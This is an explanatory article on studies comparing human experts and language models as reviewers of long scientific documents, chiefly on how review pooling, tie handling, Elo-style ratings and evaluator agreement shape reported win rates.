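# Human experts and language models on long scientific documents: which texts evaluators prefer, and what that shows

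## The comparison and why it is made

A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text and writes text in response to instructions. Since about 2023, researchers have tested such models on long scientific documents, meaning either a full manuscript, often with supplementary files, or a set of papers to be read together. Usually, an evaluator compares the model's text about the document with a human specialist's and judges which is better.

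Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared reviews by language models and human experts on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. A typical manuscript had just under 9,000 words, four figures and a couple of supplementary files, and three experts had reviewed it for the journal. Language models reviewed the same early version. Another scientist from the same subfield then judged, among other things, whether each model's review was at least as good as the best human review.

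It can be hard to choose between two reviews. One of the papers presents a faster way to simulate how molecules move. A human reviewer wanted a comparison with Car–Parrinello molecular dynamics, another common technique for this, and thought readers might be misled if the paper didn't at least mention it. A model that had opened the paper's code objected that the program passes a matrix to a standard solver without checking whether the matrix is nearly singular, which can make the calculation fail. An author could act on both points, but to say which helps more, the evaluator has to know how such simulations usually go wrong.

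### What the reviews are for

In peer review, other specialists examine a manuscript and write reviews of it before a journal or conference decides whether to publish it. The authors reply and revise, and an editor weighs the reviews and decides. A review therefore has to tell the authors how to improve the paper and help the editor decide whether to publish it.

In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) thinks models may already do the job of improving papers, but that deciding what to publish still needs an accountable editor and human reviewers whom the editor trusts. Most of the comparisons concern improving papers. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, took their human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays academics to comment on drafts before submission. Under its guidelines, reviewers should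 help the author revise and not dwell on whether the paper suits a particular journal. Even a review that does this very well could leave an editor unsure whether the main result holds.

A literature review draws on many papers to set out what researchers have found on a topic, how their approaches relate and which questions remain open. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *LitReview Arena* that a review also shapes how readers sort methods, what evidence they treat as settled and which gaps they try to fill. Asai and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, compared experts and models on a shorter version of the task, in which they answered single research questions by drawing on several papers.

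These comparisons have a practical use now because models are already reviewing papers. For its 2026 edition, the large AI conference AAAI added one labelled model review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 submissions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports what participants thought of the model reviews. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) cites a survey at another conference, ICML 2026, in which 22.5% of the reviewers working under a ban on language models said they had used one anyway. Human reviewers are also hard to find. Turner's paper on using AI in peer review had been in peer review for more than six months by October, partly because a reviewer had stopped responding.

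### Why scoring is hard

Unlike an exam question, a manuscript has no answer key listing the criticisms it deserves, and the obvious substitute, the verdict of human reviewers, is unreliable. In 2014 and again in 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, another AI conference, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Kim and colleagues recount that each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Guo found that, across 36,464 submissions to the conference ICLR 2027, one reviewer's rating correlated with the average of the other two at only 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ordering. A model that closely matches human verdicts could therefore be matching a good deal of noise. It could also match the verdict for the wrong reasons, since two reviews can both recommend rejection without sharing an objection.

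A good survey is only one way to organise a field, so scoring a model's literature review by how many references or categories it recovers from a published survey on the same topic may undervalue it. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models built tables comparing papers. Some of the columns they chose had no counterpart in the human-made tables. Scoring by overlap would have marked these columns as mistakes, but they were not significantly less useful.

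That leaves human judgment, which is slow. The longest manuscript in the *Nature* set was 22,830 words long, and the largest code submission had 8,285 files. Kim and colleagues' 45 scientists spent 469 hours producing 109 sets of judgments, or more than four hours per set. Few people are qualified to do this work. An outsider can tell whether a review is clear and polite, but may not know whether a missing comparison with Car–Parrinello dynamics matters. Kim and colleagues therefore left out any paper for which they had no scientist from the right subfield. Zhao and colleagues recruited 105 evaluators with experience of writing AI papers and matched each of them to familiar topics.

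Because expert hours are scarce, many researchers use a model judge (often called LLM-as-a-judge), a language model that scores texts or chooses between them in place of a person. King and Worthington had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 write the reviews and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judge them, so that no model judged work from its own model family. Former journal editors then judged a sample of the pairs. Kim and colleagues had people rate quality, but used a model for the narrower task of deciding whether two reviewers had made the same criticism, for 65,704 pairs of criticisms. A model judge is practical at that scale, but researchers have to check for each use whether its choices agree with those of experts.

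### What the model works from

A model can be set up to review a paper in quite different ways, but all of them are limited by the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at one time. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A 9,000-word manuscript is roughly 12,000 tokens. The standard version of GPT-4 in 2023 had a window of about 8,000 tokens, too small for the whole manuscript. Later models can easily fit the manuscript, but not necessarily its supplements, code and many related articles as well.

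Guo's setup was about as simple as possible. Each model received the conference's review form and the main text of a submission, without references or appendices and cut off at 60,000 bytes (very roughly 9,000 words). Shortening the text seems to have had little effect on the ratings. When three of the models received the full text, 67 of 68 ratings stayed the same. The check covered only the ratings, so a model that saw the appendix might still have raised different criticisms.

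King and Worthington tested the model under two conditions. In the first, the model had no tools and received the anonymised manuscript, including figures and tables, along with the instructions given to the human reviewers. In the second, it received a purpose-built prompt and could search the web, which it did about twelve times per review.

Kim and colleagues went further and ran their models as agents, which work in several steps and use tools such as file access, code or web search. Their agents could open the manuscript, figures, supplementary files and source code, run commands and look up other literature. When the material exceeds an agent's context window, the agent summarises what it has read and continues from the summary, which can omit details.

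The input for a literature review can be a single line. Zhao and colleagues gave each system a topic and asked for a review of it, so the systems also had to find the papers. The agents in their test used about 122,000 tokens per topic on average, roughly fifteen times as many as the models that wrote an answer directly.

The models and the human experts did not have exactly the same material. The rapidPeer reviewers could consult supplementary files that the model did not have. For the *Nature* papers, the agents probably used more material in practice than the human reviewers did, because the agents read the code and human reviewers often don't. One of the evaluating scientists admitted to rarely reading it because it takes too long.

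A model may also have information about a paper that was not in its input. Kim and colleagues blocked the publishers' websites so that their agents could not look up the published article or its reviews, but memorized information is harder to block. Guo gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of 60 papers that ICLR 2026 had already decided on. The model named a first author for 27 of them, all correctly.

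### The two claims

The experiments bear on the claims that human experts still outperform language models on these tasks and that evaluators' preferences can show this.

Published results conflict on whether human experts or models are better. Zhao and colleagues find that experts prefer human literature reviews, while King and Worthington find that model reviews now beat human ones of unusually high quality. Any discussion of these results should also address the claim about preferences. Models could win because evaluators like long and fluent texts, and experts could win because evaluators recognise a model's prose and distrust it, in either case without giving better advice. The way researchers turn individual choices into a score can also bias the outcome.

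Zhang and colleagues separate preference from factual assessment and from practical benefit. In one of their examples, two systems wrote surveys, and the system with the higher content rating (4.42 out of 5, against 4.20) did worse when a model had to answer specific questions about the topic using only the survey (1.97 out of 10, against 3.19). King and Worthington say they did not measure how much the revisions that followed improved the papers. An evaluator's preference is evidence about which review would help more, and probably decent evidence when the evaluator knows the field, but researchers mostly do not measure the help itself.

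The answer also matters for supervising AI. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an experimental design that uses tasks where specialists succeed but models and unaided non-specialists fail. The non-specialists try to get reliable work out of the model, and the specialists check the result at the end. The design simulates a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves, and it needs tasks on which specialists can still catch the model's mistakes.

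### Which models, and when

Differences in date may explain some of the conflict. Before 2023, researchers mostly worked on smaller parts of the problem, such as predicting from a paper's abstract whether a conference would accept it. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) places the first credible model reviews of full manuscripts around 2023, the year GPT-4 was released. GPT-4o, released in 2024, is one of the models used in *OpenScholar*, and it was also used in a study for the Peer Review Congress that compared five models with two human reviews. More models were released in quick succession after that. In the table, the GPT models and o3 are from OpenAI, the Claude models from Anthropic and the Gemini models from Google.

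| Released | Models | Comparisons and tests that used them |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Early model reviews of full manuscripts |
| 2024 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro | *OpenScholar* (GPT-4o); Peer Review Congress |
| Early 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3 | Peer Review Congress |
| November–December 2025 | Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Kim and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues (Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2) |
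| February–May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 | King and Worthington (Opus 4.8); Guo |
| July–September 2026 | GPT-5.6, GPT-6, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 Argon | Guo |
| October–November 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Hydrogen, Claude Fable 5.2 | Guo |

A study's date doesn't reliably show how recent its model is. King and Worthington's paper is from late October 2026, but it uses Claude Opus 4.8, which came out in May, and Anthropic had released two newer versions of Opus since then. Five months can make a large difference. Guo gave the same 183 randomly chosen conference submissions to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and Opus 5.5, from September. The older version rated 62% of them worth accepting, and the newer one 10%.

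## How several expert reviews become one human reference

A model usually writes one review of a paper, while several human experts review the same paper (about three in the study by Kim and colleagues, and three to six at ICLR). Researchers therefore have to decide whether to compare the model's review with one of the human reviews, the best of them, or some combination. This choice alone can change the result from a win for the model to a loss.

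### One review at random

The simplest method is to draw one review at random. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) does this for ICLR papers, in a study of where human reviewers and models look for weaknesses. Over many papers, a random draw represents the typical reviewer, so comparing it with a model's review shows whether an author would gain more from the model's review than from one more human review. On any single paper, though, the result depends heavily on which review is drawn.

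The NeurIPS experiments, in which two committees reviewed the same papers, show roughly how much expert reviewers disagree. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that in 2014 both committees accepted 22 of the 166 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 49.5%. With so few accepted papers, that figure could easily be off by eight percentage points. But the 2021 experiment covered 882 papers, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar figure, 50.6%. If the committees had accepted papers at random, it would have been about 77%, so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by much. They agreed least about the best papers. In 2021 the two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for talks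 and other special recognition, and only three papers were on both lists.

These are the decisions of whole committees, with at least three reviewers for nearly every paper. To see how noisy a single reviewer is, Cortes and Lawrence fitted a statistical model to about 6,000 scores. It treats the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as a sum of three parts:

score = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *f*ᵢ is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, *b*ⱼ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is the reviewer's personal opinion of this paper. The shared part had a variance of 1.28 and the personal part 1.27, so after a correction for generosity, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that the other reviewers didn't share. Not all of this is error, since a reviewer with unusual expertise may see a flaw that everyone else misses. But because reviewers differ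 this much, a model can beat one reviewer of a paper and lose to another.

Models may also have helped write recent human reviews. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* therefore takes its human reviews only from ICLR 2021 to 2024. Those papers and reviews were probably in the models' training data, so its model reviews are of 200 ICLR 2027 papers instead, which means the human and model reviews cover different papers. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of how models behave as reviewers, uses human reviews from 2025 and accepts that some may contain model-written text.

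### The best and the worst of several

Kim and colleagues compared each model with two human reviewers per paper. After rating all the criticisms, the evaluating scientist named the best and the worst of the human reviewers.

Beating the best of three reviewers is much harder than beating a random one. If a model were exactly as good as the three humans, each of the four would be equally likely to come first on a given paper. The model would then beat a random human half of the time, the best human a quarter of the time and the worst human three quarters of the time. In the scientists' overall judgements, GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the lowest-rated human in 73.4% of cases, about what one more human reviewer would be expected to achieve. It matched or exceeded the top-rated human in 48.6% of cases, nearly twice the expected quarter, although some of those cases will have been ties.

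Part of the top-rated reviewer's lead is also due to chance. If three equally good reviewers have scores on each paper that vary around 45% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of the three scores will average about 53.5% and the lowest about 36.5%, a gap of 17 points. Adding more papers won't shrink this gap, because the highest and lowest scores are picked separately for each paper.

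In Kim and colleagues' data, 48.2% of the top-rated reviewers' criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, against 36.2% for the lowest-rated. Some of this difference is surely real. But the same scientist rated the criticisms and picked the best reviewer, and a scientist who was generous to one reviewer's points would probably also have named that reviewer the best. This inflates the top-rated reviewers' score, so GPT-5.2's 60.0% is, if anything, more impressive than it seems. It also lowers the score of the lowest-rated reviewers, which makes the models' wins over them less convincing.

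A cleaner design would have one scientist choose the reviewers and another rate the criticisms, which would be possible for the 27 papers that two scientists assessed. Paying for careful reviews, as rapidPeer does, also raises the human standard without using the ratings to choose reviewers.

### What pooling adds

Pooling the reviews can change the result even more. Suppose that each of *k* reviewers finds a particular problem with probability *p*, independently of the others. All of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the probability that at least one finds it is

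1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.3 and three reviewers, this comes to 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657. If the paper has 20 problems, each expert finds six on average, but together they find about 13. A model that finds ten would typically find more than each expert but fewer than the three combined.

Real reviewers are not independent, partly because some problems are easier to spot than others. If a paper has equal numbers of obvious and obscure problems, and each reviewer has a 0.5 chance of finding an obvious one and a 0.1 chance of finding an obscure one, the average is still 0.3. But more of the problems that the second and third reviewers find are ones the first has already found. In the extreme case, all reviewers find the same problems and pooling their reviews adds nothing.

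| Reviewers in the pool | Share found if reviewers are independent | Share found if half the problems are obvious | Share found if all reviewers find the same problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 47% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 69% | 30% |

Researchers can pool model reviews in the same way, and may have to for a fair test. Three experts may beat a single model response simply because there are three of them. Models probably gain less from pooling, because their reviews resemble one another more than human reviews do. In Kim and colleagues' study, one model raised 26.9% of the human reviewers' points and three models together raised 46.3%, but three would have raised about 61% if their reviews were independent. If three experts complement each other better than three models do, that is an important advantage, but showing it requires a comparison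 with several reviews on both sides.

It can also make sense to compare one model report with several expert reviews combined. Anyone who wants to replace a journal's three reviewers with one model report should have to show that the report is at least as good as all three reviews together. But this comparison tests whether the model can replace a panel, so a loss for the model would not show that a single expert reviews better than it does.

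The combined reviews also include each reviewer's mistakes. Removing duplicates probably removes few of them, since two reviewers are more likely to notice the same real problem than to make the same false accusation. The formula also gives the share of pools that contain model-assisted text. If reviewers elsewhere used language models as often as those in the ICML 2026 survey (22.5%), and did so independently, 1 − 0.775³, or about 53%, of three-review pools would contain at least one review written with a model's help.

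### Showing or listing everything

The least intrusive way to pool reviews is to show them all unchanged. *OpenReviewer* (2024), which presents a model specially trained to write reviews, does this. GPT-4o received all the expert reviews of a paper, along with two model reviews, and had to pick the model review that agreed better with the experts. The expert reviews serve as the reference and don't compete with the model reviews, so the test measures how closely a model resembles the experts. Wu and colleagues point out that such scores depend heavily on the quality and coverage of the human references.

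Scores also depend on how many reviews go into the reference. In *Automated Peer Reviewing in Paper SEA*, Yu, Ding and colleagues (2024) joined all the reviews of each paper end to end and measured what share of their words reappeared in a model's review. The model recovered 41% of the words for papers from COLING 2020, a computational linguistics conference, but only 20% for NeurIPS 2023 papers, though its reviews were about the same length for both. The COLING papers had about 1.3 human reviews each and the NeurIPS papers about 4.5. The joined NeurIPS reviews averaged almost 2,900 tokens and the model's reviews about 800, so the model could hardly have recovered much more than a quarter of the words, however good its review was.

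A stack of three expert reviews also causes problems when an evaluator has to choose between the experts' text and the model's. The stack is long and repetitive, and it clearly isn't one person's review, so the comparison can't really be blind.

Researchers can avoid the repetition by splitting the reviews into single points and listing each point once, but they need a rule for when two points are the same. Kim and colleagues match two points only if they concern the same part of the paper and say the same thing about it. If one reviewer complains that a figure lacks error bars and another that its colours are hard to tell apart, the two criticisms don't match. Under this rule, a single model covers roughly a quarter of the human points, as above. In *PRAIB*, models cover 70% to 93% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised. The papers and models differ too, but a gap this large suggests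 that *PRAIB* counts matches more generously.

A list without duplicates also hides how many reviewers raised each point. An editor would normally take an objection more seriously if three people had raised it independently. The list can also be very long. Kim and colleagues' human reviewers averaged 8.8 points each, or around 25 per paper including duplicates, while the models, limited to five, averaged 4.2.

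### Reviews that a model has merged

A language model can also rewrite all the reviews as one. Yu and colleagues call this step standardisation and used it to produce training material for SEA, a system that writes reviews. They thought that any single review would be too partial to learn from, and that the different formats used by conferences would confuse the model.

Yu and colleagues first took a random fifth of their training papers and gave GPT-4 all the reviews of each paper. They instructed it to write a summary of 100 to 150 words and to combine the strengths, weaknesses and questions into lists, removing repetition but keeping the detail of each point. It also had to give a single set of scores and the final decision with reasons. Because GPT-4 was expensive, they then trained a much smaller model, Mistral-7B, to imitate these merged reviews. The resulting model, SEA-S, merged the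 reviews of all the training papers.

Experts rated a model's reviews much higher when it was trained on merged reviews instead of single ones. Yu and colleagues trained one version of Mistral-7B on merged reviews and another on one human review per paper, drawn at random. The first version wrote about 790 tokens per review and the second about 360. Twenty experts then read reviews of 20 papers by these two systems and two others. They gave the version trained on merged reviews 7.9 out of 10 overall, against 4.5 for the version trained on single reviews, and picked it as the best of the four in 90% of cases. The merged reviews also had a tidier format and GPT-4's way of writing, which may explain part of the difference.

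It is harder to tell whether the merged text is faithful to the reviewers. In one example, three models merged the same reviews of a paper on changing the artistic style of videos. The reviewers had evidently disagreed, because GPT-3.5's version lists as a strength that the results are much better than those of earlier methods, and as a weakness that the numbers show no obvious improvement. SEA-S's version includes the praise but omits the objection. It also includes the criticism that the method may not scale, which appears in neither other version, and a reader can't tell whether a reviewer said this or the model added it.

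Ten experts rated such merged reviews and gave those from SEA-S 8.8 out of 10 overall. They answered questions about repetition, contradictions and useful information, among other things, but none about whether the model had dropped or invented a point. The merging model receives only the reviews, not the paper, so it can't check which of two disagreeing reviewers is right, although Yu and colleagues suggest that merging can remove reviewers' errors.

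The merged text can also contain information that no reviewer had at first. In the video example, the SEA-S output includes a statement that the authors persuaded sceptical reviewers during the discussion phase. A model given only the manuscript has no access to this information.

A merged review is only partly human, because most of its points come from people but a model has chosen among them and written every sentence. It can still help show whether experts notice things that a model misses, if someone traces each point back to a reviewer. Merging makes this comparison fairer, because evaluators can no longer recognise the human side by its style. But a merged review can't show whether evaluators prefer human writing, since a model wrote both of the texts they compare.

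*Abstract2Appendix* (Li, Kampa and colleagues, 2024) compares combined human reviews with reviews by language models. GPT-4 merged the helpful and detailed parts of each paper's ICLR reviews into one review, with instructions not to add knowledge of its own. Two model judges then compared it with single reviews by nine language models. The paper concludes that the judges overwhelmingly preferred the human reviews, even to those of GPT-4o. But GPT-4o won 51.5% of the comparisons with Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge and 36.1% with Mixtral-8x22B.

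Even the second result doesn't show that an expert reviews better than GPT-4o. The merged human review combined the work of three to six people, and GPT-4 had already picked out the best parts. To separate these advantages from the experts' own ability, the study would also have needed to compare GPT-4o with one unedited human review, and the merged human review with several GPT-4o reviews that GPT-4 had merged using the same instructions.

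## How preferences are collected and turned into numbers

Researchers show an evaluator a human text and a model text, record the evaluator's choice, and combine many such choices into a score. Studies follow different rules for this, so two studies with identical votes could report quite different win rates.

### One blind comparison

In one comparison from Zhao and colleagues' *LitReview Arena*, an expert read two literature reviews on the brain's dopamine reward system side by side, labeled Draft A and Draft B. The expert did not know that Claude Opus 4.5 had written A and that Grok 4, a model from xAI, had written B. Both writers were models, but the procedure is the same when one is human.

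Removing the names isn't always enough to hide the source. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a public website where anyone can ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. They filter out conversations that mention a model or its developer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, have models answer research questions from scientific papers and collect the same kind of votes. They tell the models to write plain text and have another model standardize the formatting, because bold type and bullet points can sway voters. An evaluator may still guess from the style which text a person wrote.

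The drafts appear in random order. Some evaluators may favour the text on the left, and a fixed order would give the same system that advantage every time. With a random order, this bias only pulls the result towards 50%. If one evaluator in ten always chose the left-hand text, a system that would otherwise win 70% of the time would win 68%. In *SciArena*, 9,107 votes went to A and 9,392 to B, so position made little difference on balance.

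To match experts to topics, *LitReview Arena* asked them for their publications and at least five papers they knew well. Without such matching, some votes are hard to check. Three of *SciArena*'s authors reviewed 150 votes from the wider research community. They didn't know enough to assess 17 of them, and they considered 12 of the other 133 wrong.

The dopamine expert answered five questions, choosing "A", "B", "tie" or "both bad" for each. The expert preferred B for its literature coverage, support for claims, research suggestions and overall usefulness, but A for its structure. Evaluators also had to give reasons. On coverage, the expert wrote that there is no unified explanation of the dopamine circuit and that A did not explain this. Such reasons help researchers check whether an evaluator judged the content or only the prose.

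Evaluators answer different questions when they judge peer reviews. *ScholarPeer* (2026) presents a team of agents that review papers. Its evaluators compared two reviews on accuracy, depth and helpfulness, among other things, and chose which reviewer they would prefer for their own paper. The instructions were to ignore attractive formatting and not to mark a review down for being stricter than the human ones.

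### Choices, ratings and single criticisms

Evaluators can instead rate each text on a scale. Participants in the AAAI trial rated human and model reviews on nine criteria, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* compares the two sets of ratings. The ratings of human reviews were more spread out, which suggests that human reviews varied more in quality. A win rate wouldn't show this. It also wouldn't show how much better one text is than another, since a model that is slightly better on every paper wins 100% of the time.

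With ratings, one evaluator's 4 may be another's 3. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise voting because they couldn't expect so many visitors to apply a consistent standard, and Wu and colleagues note that relative preferences are often more consistent than absolute ratings.

Evaluators' standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of unchanged models, cast from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average share of only 17.1%. But in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. Voters had become harder to please, but still agreed as often on which model was better. Choices between two texts are therefore easier to compare across years than ratings or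 "both are bad" votes.

A scale can also be too coarse to separate two good texts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a test with a model judge and 7,000 pairs of answers. When the judge scored the answers separately, 59.8% of the pairs tied, but when it compared them directly, only 3.9% did. Where the scores had tied although one answer was better, the judge picked the better one 78.5% of the time when comparing directly.

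Evaluators can also judge a review one criticism at a time, as the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study did. This shows which criticisms are correct, but a review with one decisive objection may help an author more than a review with five correct but minor ones.

### Win rates and ties

The win rate is the share of comparisons that one side wins, but it depends on how ties are counted. Suppose evaluators compare 100 pairs, prefer the model's text in 40, prefer the expert's in 30 and call the other 30 ties. The model's win rate is 40% if ties stay in the total, about 57% if they are excluded, and 55% if each counts as half a win.

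| Treatment of ties | Model's win rate | Expert's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A tie counts as a loss | 40% | 30% |
| Ties are left out | 57% | 43% |
| A tie counts as half a win | 55% | 45% |
| A tie counts as a win | 70% | 60% |

There are several legitimate ways to count ties, so readers need to know which one a study uses. If a tie counts as a success for whichever side is being scored, both sides can be rated at least as good as the other in most cases. Kim and colleagues count ties this way, so GPT-5.2's 48.6% against the top-rated human means that the human was strictly better in 51.4% of cases. If a fifth of all cases were ties, GPT-5.2 would have won outright in 28.6% of all cases, or about 36% of those in which the scientist preferred one side.

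Ties and "both bad" votes can be common. They made up about 8% and 3% of the votes in *SciArena*, but Chen and colleagues count 18.7% and 17.0% in Chatbot Arena, so leaving them out there discards more than a third of the votes. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, finds that ties occur mostly between closely matched systems, so leaving them out makes a close contest look more one-sided than it was. Leaving out "both bad" votes hides the fact that a system can win most decisive comparisons and still often write reviews that nobody would want to use.

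### Ratings

With many systems, a win rate also depends on the opponents. A system that mostly meets weak ones will win often. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each system *i* a rating *R*ᵢ. On the usual Elo scale, which comes from chess, the probability that *i* beats *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400))

Two systems with equal ratings each win half the time. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, 200 points means 76%, and 400 points means 91%, or odds of ten to one. A program searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable.

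Only differences between ratings on the same leaderboard are meaningful, so ratings from separate leaderboards aren't comparable. The human drafts in *LitReview Arena* are rated 1668.8 on the main leaderboard and 1912.2 on another that includes two specialised systems, even though the writing did not improve.

Some researchers instead update the ratings after every comparison. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of speech models, does this with the rule

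new rating = old rating + *K* × (*S* − *E*)

where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, *E* is the probability of winning from the formula above, and *K* sets the size of the steps. If a system with a 22% chance wins, it gains 25 points with *K* = 32, but only 3 with the *K* = 4 of *MTalk-Bench*. The final ratings also depend on the order of the votes. *SciArena* avoids this by fitting all the votes at once, and Chiang and colleagues switched to the same method because it gives better estimates.

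The Bradley–Terry formula does not account for ties, so both *SciArena* and *LitReview Arena* count a tie as half a win for each side. According to *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), a tie then moves the two ratings closer together. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) found that Bradley–Terry rankings performed poorly when a large share of comparisons were ties, although in a simulation with generated text they performed well even when as many as half were ties.

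### What a 23% win rate means

In *LitReview Arena*, models and agents won 208 of their 904 decisive matches against human drafts (23.0%). The standard error of a win rate *p* from *n* matches is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), here 1.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 20% to 26%. This formula assumes the matches are independent. One expert can judge several matches, so the true uncertainty is probably larger, but the human drafts clearly won more often.

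It is less clear how well the best system did. GPT-5.2 has a rating of 1449.1, or 219.7 points less than the human drafts, so its chance of beating one should be

1 / (1 + 10^(219.7/400)) = 0.22

Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a rating of 400.2, should win about one match in 1,500, so the 23.0% win rate combines results from systems of very different strength. The total would also be 208 of 904 if one system had won 135 of 300 matches (45%) and the others 73 of 604 (12%). The paper's abstract nevertheless presents 23.0% as the win rate of the strongest current systems.

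The 22% for GPT-5.2 is close to the pooled win rate but inconsistent with it. The ratings imply that the nine systems would win about 5% of matches on average if each met the human drafts equally often, and that no mix of them could win more than GPT-5.2's 22%. A Bradley–Terry fit should also reproduce each side's total number of wins, so the ratings and the win count probably come from different votes or use different scales. Since the pooled rate is an average, at least one system must have won 23% or more of its matches against human drafts, and the best may have won considerably more. A count of GPT-5.2's own matches against human drafts would be better evidence than either figure.

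Smaller differences need many more votes. Lee gives a rule for the number of decisive judgments that a study needs for a 90% chance of detecting a preference at the usual 5% significance level:

*n* ≈ 2.63 / *δ*²

Here *δ* is the distance between the true win rate and 50%. Reliably detecting a preference takes 36 judgments if the true win rate is 23%, but about 730 if it is 56%. With 109 judgments, the number of sets in Kim and colleagues' study, researchers could reliably detect a preference only if one side's true win rate was about 66% or higher. Finding "no significant difference" in a study of that size is weak evidence that two reviewers are equally good.

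### When evaluators disagree

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two evaluators make the same choice. Since two people tossing coins would agree half of the time, many researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each evaluator picks each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two evaluators each choose the human text half of the time and agree on 80% of pairs, kappa is 0.6. If both choose the human text 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of pairs by chance, so the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of −0.11. Both evaluators still clearly prefer the human texts in that case, but they disagree on which pairs are the exceptions.

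The treatment of ties also affects measured agreement. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), 58 evaluators, mostly graduate students, compared chatbot answers. On the opening questions, they agreed with each other 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without them. Part of the increase occurs because excluding ties raises chance agreement from 33% to 50%.

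For 400 pairs of texts in *SciArena*, a second expert from a similar field made the same choice as the first 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.76 (which penalises larger disagreements more heavily). When experts judged their own pairs again after at least two weeks, they repeated their choice 94% of the time. Most of the disagreement between experts therefore seems to come from differences of opinion rather than carelessness.

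In *LitReview Arena*, experts agreed on overall usefulness in 86.1% of cases, but on claim support and research suggestions in only 55.6%. All five agreement figures in the paper are multiples of 1/36, so they probably come from just 36 pairs of judgments. If so, the true rate of agreement on overall usefulness could easily be anywhere from 71% to 94%.

In a simple model, low agreement between evaluators pulls the measured win rate toward 50%. Suppose that one text in each pair really is better and that each evaluator independently picks it with probability *q*. Two evaluators then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², so agreement of 82% corresponds to a *q* of 0.9, and agreement of 55.6% to about 0.67. If the language model's text is better in 80% of pairs, evaluators with 82% agreement will give it a win rate of 74%, and those with 55.6% agreement only 60%. By Lee's rule, detecting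 the preference would take about 46 judgments from the first group and 260 from the second.

Random disagreement like this makes a difference look smaller but doesn't change the winner. Disagreement is a bigger problem when evaluators want different things. If half of a field values broad coverage and the other half values a clear structure, the win rate depends on whom the researchers recruit, and more votes from the same people won't help. High agreement doesn't prove that the evaluators are right either, because they may all prefer longer texts.

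### What studies report

Researchers often don't report the details readers need to check an evaluation. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) searched 9,172 papers from major language-technology conferences for those in which people evaluated long texts written by models. They read 284 of these by hand, all from 2024 and 2025, and checked whether each reported 20 details of the evaluation, counting a detail as reported if the paper gave any information about it. They had expected most studies to report 15 or 16 of the details, but the median was seven, and only five papers reported more than 13.

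| Detail | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that evaluators judged | 98% |
| Number of texts or pairs judged | 85% |
| Number of evaluators | 77% |
| Instructions to evaluators | 52% |
| Agreement between evaluators | 46% |
| How the researchers resolved disagreements | 30% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 9% |
| Calculation of the sample size needed | 0% |

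Only 22% of the papers used pairwise comparison, and about as many used each of several kinds of rating. They most often used three evaluators, and the median sample was 170 items. With 170 decisive comparisons, a study could reliably detect a preference only if the win rate was about 62% or higher.

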